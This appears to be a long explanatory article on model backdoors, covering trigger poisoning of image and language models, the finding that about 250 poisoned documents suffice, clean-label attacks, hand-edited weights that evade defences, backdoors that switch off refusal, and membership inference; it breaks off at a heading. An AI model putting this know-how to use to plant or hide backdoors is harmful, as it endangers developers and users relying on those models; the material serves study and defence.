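# Model backdoors: how triggers control a model's output and how backdoors serve membership inference and data theft

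## What a model backdoor is and how data leakage is measured

A model backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a feature that an attacker chose in advance, the model gives the output the attacker wants. On all other inputs, it behaves almost as it would have without the tampering. Research on backdoors dates largely from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted them in image classifiers, and most work since has studied backdoors that cause wrong outputs. Fewer papers examine whether similar tampering can make a model leak its training data.

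*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. Khilar took SmolLM2, an open language model with 360 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to answer questions about capital cities. Many questions included a guess from the user, who might ask for the capital of Peru and add that it is probably Quito. Most of the training examples gave the correct answer, which for Peru is Lima, whatever the user guessed. In one example in eight, Khilar put a short fixed phrase before the question and changed the answer to match the user's guess. The fine-tuned model answers "Lima" to the question about Peru, but "Quito" when the phrase comes first.

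The phrase is the *trigger*, and the altered training examples are *poisoned examples*. The *target output* is agreement with the user, which is a pattern of behaviour rather than a fixed string. Two numbers describe how well the backdoor works. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target output. For a working backdoor of this kind, it is near 1.00 over 96 triggered prompts. *Clean accuracy* is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model gets right, and it was about 0.88 over another 96 prompts. Neither number is enough alone to judge the backdoor. A model that agreed with every user on every question would also have an attack success rate of 1.00, but its owner would quickly notice. A clean accuracy of 0.88 is not high for naming capitals, but the backdoor leaves it roughly unchanged, which matters more.

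A trigger can be any property of an input that the attacker can control and the model can learn to recognise, such as a phrase, a patch in the corner of a photograph, or even the input's length.

An adversarial example also makes a model give a wrong answer, but the attacker starts with a trained, untampered model and searches for a small change to an input that flips the answer. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker usually has to repeat the search for each input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries when the attacker can only query the model. A backdoor attacker does the work once, before or during training, and can then attach the same trigger to any input. This difference doesn't always hold, since researchers have also found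 single perturbations that fool an untampered model on most images.

Indiscriminate poisoning interferes with training to make the model worse overall. In one early case that NIST describes, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to reject good messages. Anyone who tracks the model's accuracy will notice this kind of damage. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few particular inputs and needs no trigger. A backdoor differs from both because it activates only under a condition that the owner's tests are unlikely to meet.

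### Three points of entry

An attacker can insert the rule into a model through its training data, its weights or its training code. The choice affects leakage because it largely determines what the attacker can see afterwards.

An attacker with access to the training data adds or alters some examples, and somebody else trains the model. This approach requires the least from the attacker. NIST notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. The attacker does not need to control the labels, though attacks that leave them unchanged typically need more poisoned examples. After training, the attacker usually has *black-box access*, meaning they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

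An attacker who supplies the weights publishes a pretrained model, which the victim downloads and fine-tunes on private data. The attacker knows the starting weights exactly, but fine-tuning changes them. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024) studies an attacker of this type who can only query the fine-tuned model. If the victim publishes that model, the attacker gains *white-box access*, the ability to read its weights.

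The third way to plant a backdoor is through the training code. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, assume an attacker who writes the code but never sees it run. The victim runs it in a sealed environment that releases only the finished model, which the attacker can then query. The attacker may change how the code computes the training objective and how it builds the network. Unusual-looking code is normal in both places, and a non-expert is unlikely to spot a problem. Many users may not even check. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using outside code without inspecting it by hand.

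Both access terms vary in meaning. A black-box model may return only its chosen label or a probability for every label, and the strongest membership attacks need the probabilities. NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the training data. In privacy research, a white-box attacker knows the architecture and weights but not the training data, since an attacker who already had the data would have nothing left to infer.

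### Loss and the membership game

To see how a model leaks its data at all, start with *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. A classifier takes an input and assigns a probability to each possible label. If it gives probability *p* to the correct label, the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

loss = −log *p*.

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.3. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes which way to move each weight to reduce the loss on that batch, and moves the weights slightly. The next step does the same with another batch.

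Training directly lowers a model's loss on the records in its training data (*members*), usually over many passes. The loss on other records (*non-members*) falls only to the extent that they resemble members, so a model usually has lower loss on members. This gap remains even with the usual measures against overfitting. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, used such measures when training an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier labelled 92% of unseen photographs correctly, and its accuracy on the training half was 8 percentage points higher.

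*Membership inference* uses that gap to decide whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model on patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. Attackers can also use membership inference in data extraction, where they generate many candidate texts or images and then infer which ones are real training records.

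Researchers define success through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an adversary. In the version that Carlini and colleagues use, it runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws a training set from some population of data and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger flips a coin. On one side, the challenger picks a record from the training set; on the other, a fresh record from the same population that is not in the training set.
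3. The challenger gives the adversary that record, with its correct label.
4. The adversary queries the model, may draw more data from the same population, and guesses "member" or "non-member".
5. The adversary wins if the guess matches the coin.

Blind guessing wins the game half the time. The adversary holds the complete record and can get similar data, but the game assumes that the challenger trained the model honestly. Backdoor research changes that assumption. In *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* (Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues, 2023), the adversary sees the record first and then adds poisoned examples to the training set. In *Privacy Backdoors*, the adversary gives the challenger the model's starting weights.

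The simplest membership inference attack picks one loss threshold and calls every record below it a member of the training data. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, this is right about 60% of the time. The attack is good at recognising non-members but nearly useless for identifying members. Among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should be most reliable, Carlini and colleagues found that only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, all were non-members, as the attack predicted.

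Records differ in difficulty. A plain photograph of a ship has low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a strange one may still have fairly high loss after training. A single loss threshold therefore cannot tell an easy non-member from a hard member, as *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) also notes. Judging each record against its own standard greatly improves membership inference, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024).

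### Shadow models and the likelihood-ratio attack

To learn how membership affects a model's confidence on a particular record, the attacker trains *shadow models*, which imitate the target model but use data the attacker controls, so the attacker knows which records each one was trained on. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 of them for CIFAR-10, each on a random subset of the data, and arranged the subsets so that each photograph was in half of them. Each photograph therefore has 128 confidence measurements from models trained on it and 128 from models that were not.

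Their *likelihood-ratio attack* (often written LiRA, and unrelated to a backdoor method called LIRA) compares the target model's reading with those two groups. Raw losses and raw probabilities bunch up at one end of their range, so the attack first converts the probability *p* on the correct label to

φ = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which spreads the values into something close to a bell curve. It then fits a normal distribution to the member readings, with mean μ_in and variance σ_in², and another to the non-member readings, with mean μ_out and variance σ_out². Finally it queries the target model once, obtains its φ for the record, and computes

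Λ = (density of φ under the member curve) / (density of φ under the non-member curve).

A large Λ is evidence of membership.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works better than a plain loss threshold. For an odd photograph, the shadow models average φ = 5 when it is a member and φ = 1 when it is not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target model gives φ = 4, so the ratio Λ is e⁴, or about 55, which is strong evidence of membership. For an ordinary photograph, the averages are 7.2 and 7.0 with the same standard deviation, and the target model gives φ = 7.2. A loss threshold would rank this photograph as the likelier member because its loss is much lower. But Λ is only 1.02, which is almost no evidence of membership, because the model would have been about as confident without training on it.

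The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, implies that a test on the likelihood ratio identifies the most true members at any fixed false positive rate. This guarantee applies to the ratio over complete models, which nobody can compute. The practical attack replaces the whole model with one number per record and assumes that this number follows a normal distribution. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* points out that the test may be less than optimal when that assumption fails. I think this matters little for image classifiers, where the normal distribution appears to fit well, but it is one reason to treat a weak result as a lower limit on what a model leaks.

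The larger obstacle is the computation required. A CIFAR-10 model takes about six minutes to train, so 256 of them take roughly a day on one machine. In the full version of the attack, the attacker also has to train models on the record in question. Carlini and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation. It uses only models trained without the record and tests whether the target model is suspiciously confident, and it finds at most 20% fewer members at a strict setting. For large language models, training even a few dozen shadow models is often infeasible. Still, *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls the likelihood-ratio attack the state of the art for attackers who can train enough shadow models.

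### How to score an attack

Suppose an attack gives a membership score to each of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One common summary of its performance is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct accusations against the rate of false ones at every possible threshold. The AUC also equals the fraction of member and non-member pairs in which the member has the higher score. There are a million such pairs here, so if the member scores higher in 600,000 of them, the AUC is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

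The other summary is the share of members identified under a fixed limit on false accusations. Suppose the threshold is set so that only 10 of the 1,000 non-members score above it, a *false-positive rate* of 1%. If 300 of the 1,000 members also score above it, the *true-positive rate* is 30%. If only 10 do, it is 1%, which is no better than chance.

These summaries can lead to different conclusions about which attack is worse for the people in the data. For example, attack A might recognise 20 members with certainty, while attack B recognises 200 non-members with certainty. Both guess at random about everyone else.

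| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Members found with no false accusation | 20 | about 1 |
| Members found with 10 false accusations | about 30 | about 12 |

Attack A exposes 20 people beyond doubt and attack B exposes practically nobody, yet attack B has a clearly higher AUC, and attack A's is barely better than random guessing. AUC averages over all 2,000 records, so those 20 have little effect on it.

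Accuracy can also rank real attacks in the wrong order when false positives must be rare. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues found that the loss-threshold attack had 59.4% accuracy on a balanced set of members and non-members, but a true-positive rate of 0.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Another older attack, which makes confident guesses only about outliers, was less accurate, at 53.5%, but identified 2.2% of members at the same false-positive rate. The newer likelihood-ratio attack reached 63.8% accuracy and identified 8.4% of members at that rate.

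A strict limit on false positives also matters because members are usually rare. If an attacker checks a million people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data, a false-positive rate of 1% means that the attack wrongly flags nearly 10,000 people. Even if it also finds every member, about ten out of every eleven people it flags are not in the training data. This is why Carlini and colleagues argue for rates of 0.1% or lower, and why an AUC alone is not enough to show that a model is safe from the attack.

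### Differential privacy

These scores each describe a particular attack, and a better attack may come along. *Differential privacy* limits what any attack can achieve. NIST (2025), in its announcement of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, describes it as a way to quantify the risk to people whose information appears in a dataset. A randomised training procedure satisfies the definition with parameter *epsilon* (ε) if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible results, the probability of a result in that set differs between the two datasets by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller epsilon gives a stronger guarantee. No membership attack can then have a true-positive rate above e^ε times its false-positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can correctly identify at most 0.27% of members. With ε = 8 the factor is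 nearly 3,000, and the guarantee rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. (Practical training methods usually add a second small allowance, delta, to the bound.) Poisoned examples elsewhere in the data do not weaken the guarantee, because it covers every possible dataset, but tampered training code can, because it may not carry out the procedure it claims to. Differential privacy also makes the model less useful, and Chen and Pattabiraman call this penalty severe.

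### Wrong answers and leaked data

Khilar's backdoor changes what a model outputs. NIST classes such attacks as integrity violations, and attack success rate and clean accuracy are the right measures for them. Other tampering changes how much a model reveals about its training data, which NIST classes as a privacy compromise. This tampering can leave every answer correct, so it should be measured instead by the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. An attack that succeeds in one respect need not succeed in the other. For example, a phrase that makes a model name the wrong capital does not by itself reveal which questions were in the training set. To test whether an ordinary trigger nonetheless makes membership easier to infer, Goto and colleagues scored the same models on both counts.

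## How poisoned training data ties an output to a trigger

Khilar's fine-tuning had no separate step for planting the backdoor. It lowered the loss on the altered questions in the same way as on all the others. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write down the general form. The attacker chooses a trigger *t* and a function *g*(*x*, *t*) that puts the trigger into an input *x*, then pairs each triggered input with the target output. The victim trains on the clean and poisoned examples together, which means searching for the weights that minimise

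total loss = Σ_clean −log *p*(*y* | *x*) + Σ_poisoned −log *p*(*y*_target | *g*(*x*, *t*)).

Every term is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training. To make both sums small, the model has to give the target output when the trigger is present and the correct answer when it is not. If it ignored the trigger, its loss on the poisoned examples would be high, and if it always gave the target output, its loss on the clean examples would be high.

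For images, *g* is usually a stamp:

*x'* = (1 − *v*)*x* + *vp*.

Here *x* is the original image, *p* is a picture of the trigger, and *v* is a mask with one number for each pixel. The trigger's pixel replaces the original where *v* is 1, and the original pixel stays where *v* is 0. Values in between blend the two. For example, with *v* = 0.2, a white trigger pixel (1.0) over a grey one (0.5) gives 0.6, a change that is hard to see.

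### Digits and road signs

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues put triggers on images in this way. The attacker trains the network on the victim's behalf and returns the finished weights. The attacker can also adjust the training settings, which Gu and colleagues had to do in some cases before training would converge, but the backdoor itself came from poisoned examples. The idea of a hidden trojan in a neural network is older than *BadNets*. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 paper by Geigel.

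The first experiments in BadNets used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of different digits, the researchers trained a network to read the first digit as the second whenever the pixel was bright. The attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was slightly lower than that of a network trained only on clean images (0.48% against 0.50%). Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough.

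Gu and colleagues then used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three backdoored networks classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, close to the 90.0% of the network without a backdoor. But in the network trained with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful owner might notice.

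A backdoor can still do harm, though in a weaker form, after the victim adapts the network to a new task. When the final layers of a backdoored network for US traffic signs were retrained on Swedish signs, the trigger sticker cut its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. The same sticker lowered an honestly trained network's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

### Why a few poisoned examples are enough

One example in ten is far more than an attacker usually needs. A very small model shows why. Suppose a classifier gives the target label the probability

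*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*z* + *us*)).

The number *z* is the score from the input's ordinary content, *s* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and *u* is the trigger's weight, which starts at 0. For an example whose label *y* is 1 (the target) or 0 (anything else), the gradient of the loss with respect to *u* is (*p* − *y*)*s*.

A clean example has *s* = 0, so its gradient is zero, and no amount of clean data moves *u*. A poisoned example has *s* = 1 and *y* = 1, so a training step on it raises *u* by η(1 − *p*), where η is the step size. The push is strong while the model still gets the poisoned example "wrong" and fades as it learns the attacker's answer. Adding up these steps over *N* poisoned examples gives approximately

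*u* + e^*z*(e^*u* − 1) = η*N*.

With η = 0.1 and *z* = −4 for the poisoned inputs, about 50 poisoned examples raise the target class's probability on triggered inputs from 1.8% to 50%, and about 260 raise it to 95%. The size of the clean dataset does not appear in the formula because, in a single pass through the data, more clean examples only space the poisoned ones further apart.

This calculation holds *z* fixed. In practice, the poisoned examples also change the ordinary weights, making the model more likely to give the target label to any input. Clean examples counteract that change but not the change to *u*, so they help restrict the attacker's rule to inputs that contain the trigger.

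In this model, the backdoor sits in a weight that clean records never changed, so activating it reveals nothing about those records. If an ordinary trigger does make membership easier to infer in a real network, the cause must be something this model leaves out.

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor. In its proof for linear classifiers, the attacker picks a random direction, which in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the clean data, and places the example far out along it. If the trained classifier did not give that example the attacker's label with enough margin, the example's influence on the classifier would be too strong for the clean data to cancel, so training could not have reached its optimum. The drawback for the attacker is that the example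 has to be extreme.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) reports that a trigger works best in the direction where clean data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger. It also shows that a stronger trigger in the training data can produce a weaker backdoor. In the one-weight model, suppose the training images carry a trigger ten times as bright as normal, so *s* = 10. A weight of 0.7 then already adds 7 to the score, the loss on the poisoned examples almost disappears, and learning stops. With that weight, a trigger of normal brightness would add only 0.7.

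A large trigger weight also affects the model's adversarial perturbations. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that, for linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations of the infected model point largely towards the trigger, which helps scanners find triggers.

### Poisoned examples with correct labels

*Clean-label poisoning* avoids mislabelled examples, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, which someone inspecting the dataset might notice. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, such as real speed-limit signs, and leaves their labels unchanged. After training, the attacker puts the same trigger on a stop sign to make the model classify it as a speed-limit sign.

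This attack is harder because the model can already classify the poisoned examples from their content. In the one-weight model they now have *z* = +4 and a probability of 98%, so each one barely moves *u*. Bringing a triggered stop sign to even odds would take about 29,000 examples instead of 50. Attackers therefore make the content harder for the model to recognise, for instance with a small adversarial perturbation, while keeping it clear enough that a person would still agree with the label. The trigger then becomes the easiest cue to learn. If the change brings *z* down to 0, the number of examples needed falls to about 580. These figures depend heavily on the invented starting values, but their ranking fits NIST's observation that attacks with unchanged labels typically need more poisoned examples.

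### The 250-document result

The one-weight model predicts that the number of poisoned examples matters, not their share of the dataset. Earlier work on language models had mostly assumed that the share matters and gave the attacker a fixed one, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be 260 million poisoned tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of computing power, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and ran each combination three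 times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model output nonsense, which the researchers detected by measuring *perplexity*, or e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. They compared the text the model generated after 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

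With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the standard 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor.

The curves in Anthropic's account of the study show how much the number of poisoned documents needed varies with model size. With 500 documents, all four sizes start producing nonsense at about the same point in training and end with similar increases. With 250 there is more spread, and the smallest model ends at an increase of about 240 while the others end above 400. Dilution would produce the opposite result, since the smallest model was trained on the smallest amount of clean data. The two largest models begin to change after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 may have been only slightly short of the number needed.

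Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different target output. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published checkpoint halfway through its original training, adding text that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Attack success rates were similar across runs after the same number of poisoned examples.

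Fine-tuning gave a similar result. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they fitted a formula to the attack success rate as a function of the dataset size *n* and the number of poisoned examples β:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^β).

By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit as well and that small changes to the data could produce a different one. The formula is therefore unreliable for predicting results on much larger datasets, but it summarises how little a hundredfold increase in clean data mattered in their experiments.

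### What the result leaves open about harmful outputs

Souly and colleagues chose nonsense and a change of language because both are easy to measure during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage. Before safety training, a language model tends to continue harmful text with more harmful text anyway, so the trigger has nothing to change. The researchers did plant such a backdoor during fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data. They did not show that 250 documents in the pretraining data could plant one. Anthropic says it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant than nonsense.

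The main experiments also did not include the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. As a rough substitute, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For Pythia, this reduced the attack success rate of the language-switching backdoor to close to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which had acquired its backdoor during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%.

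*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) comes closer to a harmful case by poisoning the pretraining data of models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that later learn to write computer commands. One way of writing the poisoned text left a backdoor that survived three stages of clean assistant training, while another left a much weaker one. Without the trigger, the models produced the attacker's output on at most 0.06% of prompts. The poisoned share of the data was 0.1%, so these experiments do not show whether a few hundred documents would be enough for this kind of output.

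An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used pretraining dataset. Anthropic considers access to the data the main obstacle for attackers, and points out that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

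### Where deep networks depart from the one-weight model

A deep network has no weight reserved for the trigger, so it has to build a detector out of weights that clean examples also use. Gu and colleagues found that some first-layer filters in their digit networks responded specifically to the trigger. They found no such filters in their road-sign networks, where the trigger was a sticker that appeared at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active only when the sticker was present. To turn each digit into the next one up, a backdoored network has to recognize the digit and then change the label. A single weight couldn't do this, because it can only push every input towards the same label.

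A detector built from shared weights is also imprecise. When Souly and colleagues gave Pythia strings that resembled the trigger, some of those strings activated the backdoor too. Further training on clean text largely eliminated these false activations.

Training on clean data can remove a backdoor from a real network, although it never could in the one-weight model. The attack's success rate on Pythia fell slowly as clean pretraining continued, and the speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. When they put the poisoned data at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero.

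The one-weight model also gets the effect of step size wrong. It predicts that a step size 16 times smaller requires 16 times as many poisoned examples, but for GPT-3.5-turbo the number needed for 80% success rose only about four and a half times, from 20 to 90. In Pythia, packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, which the one-weight model does not explain. Souly and colleagues suspect that a network needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn the rule, however many examples each step contains.

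### What the model has to detect

A patch of pixels or a rare word is the easiest trigger to learn. It looks much the same every time and rarely appears in clean data, so this case resembles the one-weight model. Such a trigger is also the easiest to find, because a filter can look for words that don't fit their context.

Other triggers are properties of a whole sentence. Iwahana and colleagues tested the style of the Bible or of Shakespeare, and a particular grammatical structure, as triggers. No single word reveals such a trigger, so the model has to combine evidence from many words. The stamping formula cannot describe these triggers, but the general function *g* can. Clean data may contain some sentences with the same property, and these would weaken the link between the property and the attacker's chosen output.

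The trigger can also be the person who is speaking. Krčo and colleagues backdoored speech-recognition models so that one speaker's voice produced a false transcript, whatever that person said. The attacker never has to touch the recording, and the transcript contains no trace of the trigger. However, speech recognition normally teaches a model to ignore who is talking. Krčo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned in two phases. In the first, the model learned to transcribe and to identify 251 speakers at the same time, with the loss

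*L* = *L*_transcription + 0.3 × *L*_speaker.

In the second phase, the model was trained on recordings of the target speaker with false transcripts, along with normally labelled recordings of other people. Two minutes of the target's real speech were enough when combined with 18 minutes from a voice-cloning system. On new recordings of the target, the attack succeeded 90.2% of the time for Whisper-medium and 97.0% for Parakeet, two widely used models. It wrongly activated on 1.7% and 0% of recordings of other speakers, respectively.

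These backdoors were easier to notice than those figures suggest. On FLEURS, a test set not used in either training phase, Whisper's word error rate roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%. A backdoored version of another model, Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, produced the false transcript for about a quarter of the recordings in that test set. The attacker also has to control the fine-tuning, because adding false transcripts without the first phase gave a less selective backdoor.

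A trigger can be a word that the model itself produced earlier in the conversation, as in *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026). Filters on the user's messages do not catch such a trigger.

### Inside a triggered language model

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens between the trigger and the output in Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, so that one sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French and another makes it switch to German.

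They used a method called activation patching. They first ran the model on English text followed by the real trigger and recorded the output of each *attention head*, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. They then ran it with a fake trigger of the same length and replaced one head's output with the average they had recorded for the real trigger. The effect of head *l* is

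Δ_*l* = log *p*(*y* | fake trigger, head *l* replaced) − log *p*(*y* | fake trigger),

where *y* is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means that the head carries information about the trigger. To find the heads that normally control the output language, they repeated the procedure without any trigger and compared French or German text with English text.

They took the ten most important heads from each experiment and measured the overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the index was 0.33 for French and 0.43 for German, or five and six shared heads out of ten. Across all the models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while lists drawn at random would give less than 0.01. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over components that the model already uses for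 language. This is convincing for the shared heads, but at the low end only three heads in ten are shared. Removing the shared heads disrupted German much more than French. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default for these models.

Patching whole layers showed that information about the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, well before the main language heads in the 8-billion-parameter model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a later study of the same model, reports that between these stages the trigger's signal travels along directions in the activations that the model's normal language processing does not interfere with. The trigger may therefore use the model's usual components to produce French, but a defender who looks for signs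 of French in the middle layers may miss it.

Other experiments suggest that backdoors with different triggers share mechanisms inside the model. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted eight backdoors in the same models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, and so did removing a backdoor that put the text in capitals. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully effective when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that producing a fixed sentence may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general change in behaviour does.

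All of these outputs are harmless, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also take over existing components or need their own. Iwahana and colleagues offer some evidence from backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger, they averaged the change it caused in the model's activations at every layer. In the early layers, the similarity between these changes varied with the kind of trigger. From the middle layers onwards, two triggers of the same kind caused changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 between a rare word and a literary style, which are different kinds of trigger. These results are consistent with the model detecting different triggers in different ways and then switching off refusal through a shared mechanism. But the triggered models also gave similar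 answers, and Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the similarity.

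## How a backdoor is written into a model's weights, and whether it survives fine-tuning

Poisoned training examples affect a model only by changing its weights, so an attacker who can edit the weights can write the backdoor in directly. The attacker needs access to the model file but not the training data, and editing the weights takes far less computing power than training a model.

A single unit can hold such a rule. One common type, the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the trigger is three bright pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the attacker sets one unit to compute

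*h* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2.5).

When all three pixels are fully bright, *h* = 0.5. When two are bright and the third is black, the sum is only 2, so *h* = 0.

The attacker then gives the unit an outgoing weight of 20 to the score for "speed limit". If the network scores a stop sign at 6 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit", and these are the only two labels, its probability for "stop" is 99.3%. When the trigger is present, the unit outputs 0.5 and adds 0.5 × 20 = 10 to the "speed limit" score. That score rises to 11, and the probability for "speed limit" becomes 99.3%. Without the trigger, the unit adds nothing and the scores are the same as before the edit.

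Lowering the threshold makes the trigger more reliable but also makes the model more likely to misread ordinary photographs. In a dim photograph where the three pixels each reach only 0.8, the sum is 2.4 and the attack fails. With a threshold of 2, the attack would work, because the unit would add 8 to the score for "speed limit". But the unit would also add 6 for an ordinary photograph whose pixels happened to be 1, 1 and 0.3, enough for the model to misread a stop sign with no trigger on it.

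### Handcrafted backdoors

Most units in a trained network already do something, so the attacker has to find some that can be changed without much loss of accuracy. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) did this for image classifiers by switching units off one at a time and checking the accuracy on about 100 images. In a convolutional network, they could alter about 90% of the individual filters and lose less than 5% in accuracy.

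They then adjusted the weights until the chosen units responded very differently to clean and triggered images. To measure the difference, they fitted one normal curve to a unit's outputs on clean images and another to its outputs on triggered images. The separation is one minus the area where the curves overlap, and they raised it above 0.99.

Across four datasets and four network architectures, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than about 3%. The attacker needed none of the training data, only a few similar images. However, the network has to be able to detect the trigger. One face-recognition network was trained on photographs with no recognisable face content in the corners, and it barely responded to a patch there. Hong and colleagues used a watermark for that network instead.

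An attacker who edits weights by hand can also anticipate defences. Very large weights are easy to spot, while fine-tuning or random noise can erase very small changes. Hong and colleagues therefore kept the edited filter weights below the largest original weight in the same layer. They argue that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edit to it. They don't prove this, but they compare the problem to automatically finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program. They suggest that whoever trains a model should supply a cryptographic proof that they ran the agreed computation.

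Later researchers applied the idea to language models. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) traces one line of this work to BadEdit, which treated inserting a backdoor as a form of *model editing*, a set of methods for changing one specific behaviour of a model while leaving the rest alone. In a 2023 public demonstration, the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

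### Lazarus

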